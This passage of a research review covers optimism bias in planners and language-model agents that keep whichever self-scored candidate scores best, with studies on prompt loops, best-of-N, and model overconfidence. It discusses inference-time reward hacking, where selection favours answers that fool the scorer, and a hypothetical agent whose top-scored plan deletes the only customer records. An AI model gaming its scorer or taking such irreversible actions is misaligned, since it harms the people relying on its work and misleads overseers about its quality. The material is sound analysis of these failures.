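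The strength of the optimism depends on the units of reward, because the penalty stays the same when rewards are rescaled. If every reward were a tenth as large, the gamble would score −0.70, less than the sure payoff of 0.1.

### Holding the environment to its true probabilities

Levine's correction lets the agent revise its own actions but not the environment. It uses variational inference, which replaces an exact answer with the closest one from a restricted set. Here the set contains only those distributions of trajectories in which the next states follow their true probabilities. The score then becomes

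Q = r + E[V]

and the gamble is worth −8.5 again. The agent still chooses somewhat randomly, but it now takes the gamble less than once in 10,000 choices. SAC, the algorithm that many of the earlier experiments used as a baseline, follows this corrected version.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, proved how the two versions are related. They define a family of agents with a parameter η, which minimize

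(1/η) × log E[exp(η × total cost)]

where the total cost also includes a term that keeps the policy random. For small η, this is roughly the average cost plus η/2 times its variance. A positive η therefore makes the agent risk-averse and a negative η makes it risk-seeking. Levine's corrected version is the limit as η approaches 0, and the uncorrected one is the limit as η approaches −1, the risk-seeking end of the range.

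When actions have certain results, every agent in the family has the same optimal policy. Tests in deterministic environments therefore cannot reveal the fault.

### Imitating lucky returns

The Decision Transformer, a sequence model from 2021, also infers actions from an assumed success. It trains on recorded trajectories to predict the next action from the history so far and the return that followed. The user then sets a high target return, and the model produces the actions that usually preceded such a return in the data.

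Suppose the warehouse records contain equal numbers of trips by each route. Only the shortcut ever returned 7, so a robot with a target of 7 takes the shortcut every time and averages 2. With a target of 6, it takes the longer route every time and gets 6. More records would not change either choice, because they would contain the same pattern.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated the problem with three actions that appeared equally often in the data. One always paid 1. The other two were gambles that lost on average, and one of these paid 1 half the time but averaged −2.5. Among the trajectories that returned exactly 1, two thirds came from the sure action and one third from this gamble. An agent with a target of 1 copies these proportions and averages

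2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

even with infinite data, although it could get 1 every time. The selected trajectories show the gamble only when it won.

Paster and colleagues also proved that an agent perfectly imitating the successful trajectories reaches its target reliably if and only if selecting those trajectories leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. The gambling task fails this condition because selecting for a return of 1 raises the gamble's apparent chance of winning from 50% to 100%.

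### ESPER

Their remedy, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of similar behavior:

1. A neural network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help a second network predict how the environment responded.
2. ESPER computes the average return of each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the current state and the cluster's average return.

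In the gambling task, a good clustering groups trajectories by action, whatever the outcome. The gamble that sometimes returns 1 is then labeled −2.5, and only the sure action is labeled 1.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, the pessimistic critic. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the data came from a player who always used that column. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the agent got 1 for creating a tile of 128. The table gives each method's best average return, where 1 is the maximum:

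| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives a much lower average for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, at most 0.2. ESPER did better by either figure. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames did not help the Decision Transformer, while ESPER's returns moved closer to their targets.

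CQL solved the gambling task because its critic averages over wins and losses instead of singling out the actions that preceded a win. ESPER depends on a good clustering. When Paster and colleagues trained it with various settings on the gambling task, the agents did worse if their clusters contained information about the environment's luck. ESPER also needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

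### When imitating success is safe

Imitating successful trajectories does not always encourage gambling. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that it never lowers the success rate if "success" is the true objective and the imitation is exact. For a single choice, the rule is

new probability = old probability × action's success rate / average success rate

An action that succeeds more often than average becomes more common, but the resulting improvement can be tiny. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent starts by choosing them equally, one round of imitation raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

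The problem arises when "success" means a return above some threshold. Russo shows how to avoid a threshold by rescaling returns to between 0 and 1 and labeling each trajectory a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. If −93 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1, the shortcut succeeds 95% of the time and the longer route 99%. A robot that initially took both routes equally often would then take the longer route 51% of the time. If success instead meant a return of at least 7, the robot would always take the shortcut.

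A moderately high threshold can still help, because it separates good actions from mediocre ones more sharply. Russo's example has 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1. One option averages 0.9 and varies little. The other 99 average 0.5, and their rewards are often close to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.8, the good option succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one 30%. With a threshold of 0.99, these rates fall to 1.5% and 6.4%, so imitation makes the good option rarer.

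The agent loses little in this example, since a random choice averages only 0.504 and no option averages less than 0.5. In the warehouse, the same mistake leads the robot to the edge of the dock.

Russo also distinguishes good actions from lucky responses by the environment. Imitation copies the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". In text generation, adding a given word to a given text always has the same result, so this distinction disappears.

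### Searching for a cooperative future

The Trajectory Transformer, another sequence model from 2021, predicts states and rewards as well as actions. It plans with beam search, a method from language processing that extends many candidate sequences at once and keeps the best ones. This is reasonable when the agent controls the whole sequence, but in planning the environment determines the states. A search that keeps the sequences with the highest predicted returns therefore selects favorable states along with good actions.

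*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor et al., 2022) gives an example with two actions. The first returns 10 or −10 and the second returns 6 or 4, each with equal probability. The second averages 5 and the first averages 0, but the Trajectory Transformer's beam search picks the first because one of that action's predicted outcomes returns 10. A Decision Transformer with a target return of 10 makes the same choice. The Trajectory Transformer can make this mistake even when every prediction is correct, unlike the planners that exploited errors in their models.

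As with errors in a model, a wider search makes this mistake more likely. If an action has a 10% chance of a large gain, a search that samples its outcome 20 times has an 88% chance of finding that gain.

Villaflor and colleagues' method, SPLT, trains one model of the agent's behavior and another of the environment's response. Each model can produce up to 16 variations, so the planner compares up to 256 combinations. It scores each behavior by its lowest predicted return across all the responses, then picks the behavior with the highest score. In the example, the first action scores −10 and the second scores 4, so SPLT chooses the second.

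Planning for the worst outcome replaces optimism with caution, but the planner no longer maximizes the average return. It would choose an action that returns 6 or 4 over one that returns 3 or 30, because the first action's worst return is higher. It can still be overconfident if its environment model leaves out a rare disaster.

### Driving behind a car that may brake

Villaflor and colleagues first tested these methods on a simulated road with two cars. The car in front was equally likely to brake hard at the last moment or speed up, and the agent could not tell in advance which it would do. The agent earned reward for distance and lost 100 for a crash. All methods learned from about 100,000 recorded steps by drivers of varying aggressiveness.

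| Method | Average return | Trips without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% |
| Imitation of all recorded drivers | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return in the data as target | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, best driver's average as target | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, standard search | 58.8 | 100% |
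| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 92% |

With the highest target, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the front car braked. Tuning the target by hand prevented this, but Villaflor and colleagues found that the best value was quite arbitrary and had to be identified through trials in the environment. The standard Trajectory Transformer avoided crashes because its search discarded unlikely sequences, which kept it close to plain imitation.

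The results were less clear in the CARLA driving simulator. On routes through an unfamiliar town in dense traffic, SPLT succeeded 96.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the Decision Transformer with the highest target and 89.0% for the Trajectory Transformer. But IQL, which learns values from the data without planning, reached 99.0%. On a second set of routes with lane changes and highways, the Decision Transformer with the highest target had 1.7 collisions per kilometer and SPLT had 1.9, but this difference was well within the variation between training runs. The experiment on the two-car road is therefore the strongest evidence that optimism caused the crashes.

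### Choosing which bear to meet

A planner can make a similar mistake without aiming for a high return if its model leaves out something the agent will observe. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can stay home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest. In the forest it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear gives 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The best policy in the forest is to hug the teddy bear and run from the grizzly, which averages 0.5, so the agent should stay home.

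Suppose the agent's model predicts the reward from the planned actions, without predicting which bear will appear. In the data, the agent saw the bear before it acted, and most of the bears it hugged were teddy bears. The sequence "visit the forest, then hug" therefore usually preceded a high reward, so the model predicts a high reward for it. The planner then acts as though deciding to hug would make the bear a teddy bear.

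The prediction depends on how well the agent behaved when it collected the data:

| How often the agent treated the bear correctly | Predicted reward for visiting and hugging | Average reward the agent earned in the forest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Only the first prediction is correct for an agent that commits to hugging before it sees the bear. Once the agent treats the bear correctly more than about 73% of the time, the prediction exceeds 0.6 and the planner leaves home. The planner therefore becomes more optimistic as the agent's behavior improves, and more data from the same policy only confirms the prediction.

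Statisticians call the unseen bear a confounder because it influences both the action and the reward. The remedy is to give the model a variable through which the bear influences the action. Rezende and colleagues used the agent's intended action, which random exploration sometimes replaced. The model predicts this intention as a chance event, then predicts the reward from the intention and the action taken.

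For the agent that treats the bear correctly 90% of the time, the model learns that the agent will intend to hug in half of all visits. Hugging then returns 0.85 on average. In the other half, hugging would return −0.35, so running away, which returns 0, is better. The forest's value is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.43, and the planner stays home. The method needs some random exploration, because otherwise the data would never include cases where the agent acts against its intention.

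Rezende and colleagues tested this case with data from an agent that visited the forest half the time and treated the bear correctly 90% of the time. The policy trained in the uncorrected model had a predicted reward above 0.6 but earned less. With the corrected model, the policy earned 0.6, matching its predicted reward. The correction also raised the rewards of planners in MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts.

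### Why MuZero did fairly well

MuZero's model also predicts rewards and values from a sequence of actions without predicting observations, yet it did surprisingly well in the bear task. Rezende and colleagues examined its search trees and found several reasons:

- MuZero's value estimate for the first action, visiting the forest, is correct. It averages over both bears, because the agent chose that action before it met either one.
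- The learned policy steers the search away from the forest unless visiting it is already the most probable action.
- MuZero averages the estimates from all parts of a branch, so the correct first estimate loses its influence only after many simulations.
- A version that includes chance events in the search has more branches to cover. It therefore searches less deeply and relies more on the correct first estimate.

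These protections weaken as the search gets longer, because deeper estimates then count for more. In tests that searched every branch to a fixed depth, the uncorrected model misled the agent at depths of three or more. Villaflor and colleagues also cite a chess experiment in which a version of MuZero treated the opponent as an unknown part of the environment. It performed catastrophically worse than the usual version, which plans for an opponent who is trying to win.

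### Sequence models and diffusion planners in 2025 and 2026

Newer planners can still have this fault. A diffusion planner gradually turns random noise into a plan, much as image generators produce pictures. Banerjee and Schneider (2026), in *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search*, applied Diffuser, a planner that generates actions and their results together, to a robot searching for a hidden target. In Diffuser's plans, the robot found the target with its first look. This made a systematic search unnecessary within the plan, and the planner failed to produce action sequences that covered the whole area.

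Banerjee and Schneider's planner instead generates only actions, based on what the robot currently knows about the target's position. A separate network estimates each action sequence's reward, averaged over the places where the target might be. In a row of 16 cells, where the robot could inspect up to three cells at a time, the planner found the target in the fewest possible looks. On an eight-by-eight grid, it needed fewer looks than the tree search and the other learned methods tested, including IQL. The comparison did not include Diffuser, so it does not measure how much the optimism hurts performance.

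In games against an opponent, a high return in the data may mean only that the opponent played badly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) discusses an earlier variant of the Decision Transformer that addresses this by training on worst-case returns. Those returns are accurate only if the game has no randomness of its own, so the variant can still fail in games that also involve chance.

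*Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (2025) introduces L-MAP, a planner that searches over short sequences of actions. On simulated robots with added randomness, it consistently outperformed the Trajectory Transformer, CQL and IQL. CQL and IQL both learn average values, so L-MAP's advantage over them can't come from avoiding this kind of optimism. The shorter search over action sequences may therefore also explain part of its lead over the Trajectory Transformer.

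## Language-model agents that pick among options they score themselves

Agents built on language models often choose their next step much as a sampling planner does. The agent writes several candidate answers, plans or program edits, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. The score may come from the same language model, from a small set of test questions, or from a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate a response. All of these are proxy scores, meaning they measure true quality imperfectly, so the optimizer's curse applies and the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. Whether the agent also makes worse choices depends on which candidates the errors favor.

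### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. Small models from the Qwen family sorted questions into 50 types (a task named TREC), sorted bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) or solved school math problems (GSM8K). Each round of the loop worked as follows:

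1. The model read its current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions.
2. It answered the same small set of test questions with each version.
3. The loop adopted the version with the highest score if that version beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang call this greedy acceptance.

They measured true quality on 600 other questions that played no part in the selection.

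Their formula for the expected overstatement treats the candidates' true effects as normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the measurement errors as independent with standard deviation e. On average, the measured gain of the best-looking candidate is too high by

(1 − h²) × σ × k

Here σ = √(s² + e²) is the spread of the measured gains, and h² = s²/σ² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences. h² plays the same role as the weight a in Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula. k is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per candidate, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

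Suppose there are four candidates, and the true spread and the noise are both 5 points. Then σ is 7.07 and h² is 0.5, so the overstatement is 0.5 × 7.07 × 1.03, or about 3.6 points. This is half of the winner's measured lead of 7.3 points over the average candidate. With sixteen candidates, the overstatement and the winner's true lead both rise to 6.3 points.

The noise in a measured gain depends mainly on the number of test questions. In Hu and Tang's runs, the standard error was roughly 4 to 11 points with 16 questions and 1 to 3 with 256. If there are four candidates and their true gains have a spread of 5 points, the chosen candidate's gain is overstated by 7.0 points when the noise is 8 points and by 0.8 points when the noise is 2.

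The formula describes the best-looking candidate before the loop decides whether to adopt it. Adopting only changes that appear to be improvements adds more bias when most changes are harmful. If a single rewrite makes the model 5 points worse and the noise is 5 points, the rewrite still looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the measured change is too high by 7.6 points on average, so the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points when the model has actually become 5 points worse.

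Harmful rewrites were common. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace. In the first round, where the formula's assumptions fit best, the estimated gains from adopted changes were too high by an average of 9.1 points with 16 questions. The model, adjusted for adoption, predicted 9.0. Its errors were larger in some individual settings, such as Banking77, where the gains were overstated by 12.9 points and the model predicted 7.0.

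### Inflated scores and real losses

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study whose design they had fixed in advance, with eight runs for each setting. The final scores of greedy loops exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

On TREC, the noise also led to worse choices. The smaller model's true gain was 13.7 points with 16 questions and 24.2 with 256, and a larger model's rose from 14.0 to 20.4. On the math problems, using more questions brought the reported score closer to the true score but didn't clearly increase the true gain. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the reported score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop small enough to be chance.

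Two widely used prompt optimizers had the same problem. GEPA revises an instruction after examining its failures and returns the version with the best score on a fixed set of validation questions. MIPROv2 writes a pool of instructions first and then searches among them. The table shows gains in points with 16 validation questions:

| Optimizer and starting point | Task | Gain on validation questions | Gain on unseen questions |
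|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one-sentence instruction | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, one-sentence instruction | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, one-sentence instruction | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA, its own best program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, its own best program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| MIPROv2, one-sentence instruction | Banking77 | 5 | −1.6 |

These figures concern the scores that the optimizers use internally. GEPA's developers reported their published results on separate test questions.

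A larger validation set made GEPA's scores much more accurate but did not make its final programs better. Scoring each candidate takes more computation on a larger set, so with the same computing budget GEPA collected 9 programs with 256 questions and 91 with 16. Having more programs to choose from apparently made up for the noisier scores. MIPROv2 compares nearly the same pool of instructions at either size, and on TREC its true gain rose from 5.8 points with 16 questions to 11.4 with 256.

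### Why stricter acceptance did not help

If a loop adopts too many harmful changes, stricter rules for adopting them might seem to be the answer. Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three such rules, each using 16 questions:

- A significance test adopted a change only if chance was an unlikely explanation for its gain. On TREC, this gave up 7.4 points of true accuracy with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.
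- A Bayesian rule shrank each gain toward what earlier pilot runs had led them to expect. Its final accuracy was 2.1 points lower than that of greedy acceptance, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher.
- A confirmation rule chose the winner on half the questions and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points lower, which could be chance.

The rules did improve single decisions on fresh questions, mainly by adopting fewer changes. Over a whole run, greedy acceptance may already be stricter than it looks, because the loop reuses the same questions. An instruction that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score, and later candidates have to beat it. This would protect the loop from some harmful changes but could also block real improvements. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this explanation but did not isolate the cause.

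Extra questions were more reliably useful for correcting the reported gain. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in that gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This took about a tenth as much work as scoring the candidates, but it doesn't change which instruction the loop chose.

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, studied agents that write code or use tools, which Hu and Tang did not test. A coding agent repeatedly edited the program around a fixed language model, and the program with the highest training score was selected. On all five benchmarks, the selected programs passed a smaller share of unseen tasks than of training tasks. Selection probably explains part of the gap, but the researchers had also removed tasks with unstable results from two of the training sets, so those sets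 were not fully comparable to the unseen tasks.

Their method makes the coding agent write down what it expects from each edit and compare this with the result. In one case, the agent predicted that answering from a summary would help with long tasks. The edit fixed five tasks but broke four, so the agent limited it to cases with no usable answer. The narrower edit fixed five more tasks and broke none. The success rate on unseen tasks was 2 to 15 percentage points higher with these notes than without them. The notes may help the agent distinguish real effects from luck, but they also help it remember what it has tried.

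An agent can also choose an option that doesn't have the highest score. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses its final prompt by reasoning over the whole search history, and it often rechecks promising prompts on additional examples. The researchers observed that its choice could do better on the test set than the prompt with the highest validation score. The agent beat GEPA on four tasks, including a set of command-line tasks where it scored 53.3% against GEPA's 42.2%. However, the agent controlled the entire search, so the result doesn't show how much the final choice contributed.

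### Why more candidates can make the answer worse

Best-of-N sampling generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If all candidates have equally noisy, normally distributed scores, the winner's true quality keeps rising with N, though its score rises faster. Quality falls only if the scoring errors are especially large among bad candidates.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and get a score of 8, while 69% are wrong and get a 5. The remaining 1% are wrong in a way that fools the scorer, which gives them a 10. Best-of-N picks a correct answer if the candidates include at least one correct answer and none that fools the scorer. The probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.69^N:

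| Candidates (N) | Picks a correct answer | Picks an answer that fools the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 5 | 79% | 5% |
| 10 | 88% | 10% |
| 50 | 61% | 39% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The average proxy score keeps rising as the agent samples more candidates. The first ten or so mainly help it find a correct answer, but later ones mainly help it find a wrong answer that the scorer rates highly.

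Scores need not fall into such neat groups. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of score are normally distributed, small samples favor the kind with the higher mean and very large samples favor the kind with the wider spread. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

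N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

The turning point is about 90 candidates when the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations differ by 0.5. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is 66 million. A small error in the estimated spread can therefore move the turning point a long way.

Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. They also propose a stopping rule that fits two normal distributions to the scores seen so far and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. The rule saved computation and improved accuracy where best-of-N would have become less accurate. It did not improve accuracy where more candidates kept helping, and it can fail if wrong answers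 score higher on average.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived how the expected loss depends on N. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with scores between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of a better way of answering by at most

C/N + ε√N

The error ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary answers, and C measures how rare good answers are. If one answer in ten is good, C is 10, and with ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.54 for 20 candidates, 0.20 for 100 and 0.33 for 1,000. The second term grows because a scorer can be accurate on ordinary answers and badly wrong on rare ones, which a larger sample is more likely to include. Huang and colleagues proved that for some problems the loss itself grows in proportion to √N, apart from logarithmic factors.

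Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can increase an answer's chance of selection:

1. It generates N candidates and scores them.
2. It gives each candidate the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The designer chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the weights average 1.
3. It goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first one it accepts.

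In the earlier example with β = 1, λ is 4.95. The weights are 0.05 for an ordinary wrong answer, 3.05 for a correct one and 5.05 for one that fools the scorer. The algorithm picks a correct answer 0.30 × 3.05 ≈ 92% of the time and one that fools the scorer 5% of the time. Once N is large enough for the algorithm to work as intended, increasing it further doesn't change these rates.

The choice of β still matters. With β = 0.01, only wrong answers that the scorer overrates get any weight, as in best-of-N with a very large sample. With β = 10, the weights are so similar that the algorithm picks a correct answer only 36% of the time. Huang and colleagues proved that with the right β the loss is at most about ε√C, or 0.03 in the numerical example above, and that no method can guarantee much better. The best β depends on ε and C, which the designer may not know.

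In one experiment, a small model, Phi-3-Mini, generated up to 8,192 answers to each GSM8K problem. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer, using reward models of increasing size:

| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The new method prevented the loss with the weakest scorer but gave no advantage with the two strongest. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues think this is because each answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-N can do nearly as well in that case. The comparison also favors their method somewhat, because they used the best β for each setting but a fixed N for best-of-N.

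### HedgeTune

Another approach is to keep best-of-N and tune N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average true quality of the winner has at most one turning point as N grows. It may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A search for the peak therefore can't settle on a lower one.

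Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u, where 0.9 means that the answer outscores 90% of the others. It then looks for the N at which adding candidates stops changing the average true quality:

average of [true quality × (1 + N × ln u) × u^(N − 1)] = 0

In the earlier example, the correct answers lie between the 69th and 99th percentiles, and the solution is N = 10. HedgeTune can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which draws a candidate at random, favoring high scores, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

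Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, altering the scores so that the proxy was wrong only at the top. Even when only the top 5% of responses were mis-scored, the tuned softer method got about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once there were roughly 50 candidates or more. They then trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, their standard of true quality. Wherever true reward under best-of-N peaked and then fell as candidates were added, they found a setting of the softer method that kept it at the peak. In some cases the small model's scores were misleading throughout, and the best setting gave them no weight.

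The true scores are the main expense, although the designer needs them only once and can get them from a slower, more expensive judge. The sample of answers given true scores must also include the rare ones that cause the decline. If 1% of answers are bad but get high scores from the agent's own scorer, a sample of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time. HedgeTune would then find no decline in the example and recommend as many candidates as possible.

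### Tree search over sentences

A language model can also search step by step, scoring partial answers and extending the promising ones. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, used the search method of the game-playing program AlphaZero on Llama2-7B, an older language model. Each action was one line of text, and a trained value network estimated whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer. The researchers compared this search with their own version, ReSCALE, on GSM8K and on Game24, where the task is to make 24 from four numbers:

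| Search budget | AlphaZero search, GSM8K | ReSCALE, GSM8K | AlphaZero search, Game24 | ReSCALE, Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

The AlphaZero search lost accuracy at the largest budget, though on Game24 the drop was only 1.4 points, slightly more than the variation between settings. ReSCALE kept improving with the same language model and value network, so inaccurate values alone can't explain the decline. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that in failed searches, the AlphaZero search had used most of its budget on a few actions. It also favors the action it has visited most, so better alternatives were unlikely to be chosen.

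ReSCALE spreads its simulations more evenly. With eight possible first steps and 24 simulations, it tries each step once, drops the worse half, tries the remaining four twice each, and then tries the last two four times each. Replacing this procedure with AlphaZero's rule lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in a separate test. Overestimation may still contribute to the decline, because a step with an inflated early value gets more visits, but the study did not measure errors in the value estimates.

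In some searches, a single model both proposes the steps and scores them. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the model scored how much each step added instead of how good the whole solution looked. On questions that required several web-style lookups, a tree search with random choices answered 21.5% correctly, which was worse than independent attempts followed by a vote (26.8%). Adding the model's scores raised this to 30.9%, and shifting toward the highest-scoring branches as the budget ran out raised it to 38.8%. Self-assigned scores can therefore be useful even if they are biased. The paper did not compare the two kinds of score, so it is unclear whether scoring each step's progress reduced overestimation. Errors could also add up, because each partial solution's value is the previous value plus the new score.

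### Imagining an action before taking it

Before acting, agents that browse websites or operate computers can ask a language model what each action would do. In an example from *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), an agent about to click "Purchase" predicts the next page and changes its plan if that page shows an unintended charge. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that WebDreamer, which simulates each candidate action and picks the best, performed worse when it simulated further ahead.

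The simulation adds another source of error to the score. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), a language model simulated Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. When the model did not know the other players' moves, plans looked more successful in the simulation than when the researchers replayed them in the real game. Using the simulation to choose among candidate moves helped mainly when the model knew the other players' moves.

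More accurate simulations help. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models choose the right action far more often when they can see each candidate's true outcome. When they see a language model's own predictions instead, they can do worse than with no simulation at all.

### When the winner is dangerous

Nearly all these experiments measure average accuracy or success, so a harmless mistake counts as much as a disaster. Suppose an agent must free space on a company's server. It can safely compress old logs, but one in 100 of its plans deletes the only copy of the customer records. If the score depends only on how much space a plan frees, the deletion may rank first. The chance that the agent deletes the records then grows from 1% with one candidate plan to 63% with 100, as in the best-of-N example.

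The best number of candidates depends on the size of the possible loss. In the earlier best-of-N example, suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and an ordinary wrong answer 0. If an answer that fools the scorer is also worth 0, ten candidates are best. If it is worth −10, three are best. If it is worth −100, adding even a second candidate lowers the expected value. An N tuned for accuracy could therefore be far too high for an agent that can delete files or make payments. InferenceTimePessimism would still pick the dangerous option 5% of the time at β = 1, because its weights depend on scores and not on the harm an option could do.

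*R-WoM* (2025) gives irreversible actions as one reason for agents that operate computers to simulate outcomes, and its agent then picks the action with the highest estimated reward. The best-of-N results show that selection can favor bad options, and it is plausible that the same happens with irreversible actions. But a brief search found no experiment that measured whether choosing among more self-scored candidates leads to more harmful deletions, mistaken payments or similar losses.

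Stricter acceptance rules may be more useful for actions such as payments and deletions than they were in Hu and Tang's loops. In those loops, rejecting a good change reduced accuracy, and a later round could replace a bad one. With a payment or deletion, rejecting a good plan may only cause a delay, while accepting a bad one can cause a permanent loss. A second check on fresh cases could then be worthwhile even if it lowers the average score, provided there are enough cases to reveal a rare harm. Ten trips along the dock often weren't enough for the warehouse robot.

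## Language-model agents that overrate their chances and store inflated scores

Choosing among scored candidates inflates the winner's score even if the scores are right on average. Language models often also overestimate their own chance of success before any selection takes place. Like the parked warehouse robot, an agent with such inflated estimates may act when it should do nothing.

### The contract experiment

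Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models contracts for short Python programming tasks. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Each model could solve half of the tasks it was offered. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one with perfect knowledge of its abilities would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

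For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. Each trial had nine contracts, with the earlier ones still in context, and each model completed 512 trials. The instructions urged models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

If p is the chance of success, a contract earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. To maximize average profit, a model should accept whenever p is above 50%. All the models overestimated p, and their average estimates were still above 50% at the ninth contract.

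This inflation makes a model less able to use the information its estimates contain about its abilities. Suppose the estimates average 60% for tasks it can solve and 40% for tasks it can't, with a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups. If the model accepts every task with an estimate above 50%, it takes 69% of the solvable tasks and 31% of the others, and earns $0.19 per contract. If every estimate is 30 points higher, it takes 98% of the solvable tasks and 84% of the others, and earns only $0.07 per contract, even though the estimates rank the tasks in the same order.

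Some models learned from their failures. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those it was offered. Its profit rose, although it became no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Across the models that improved, most of the extra profit came from accepting fewer contracts.

### Risk-averse models that accept bad bets

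Barkan and colleagues also tested whether each model's decisions were consistent with its stated estimates. They grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far and, for each group, looked for the estimate above which the model tended to accept them. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of each model's decisions.

A threshold also reveals how the model weighs gains against losses, because at the threshold it is indifferent between accepting and declining:

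threshold × utility after winning $1 + (1 − threshold) × utility after losing $1 = utility of staying put

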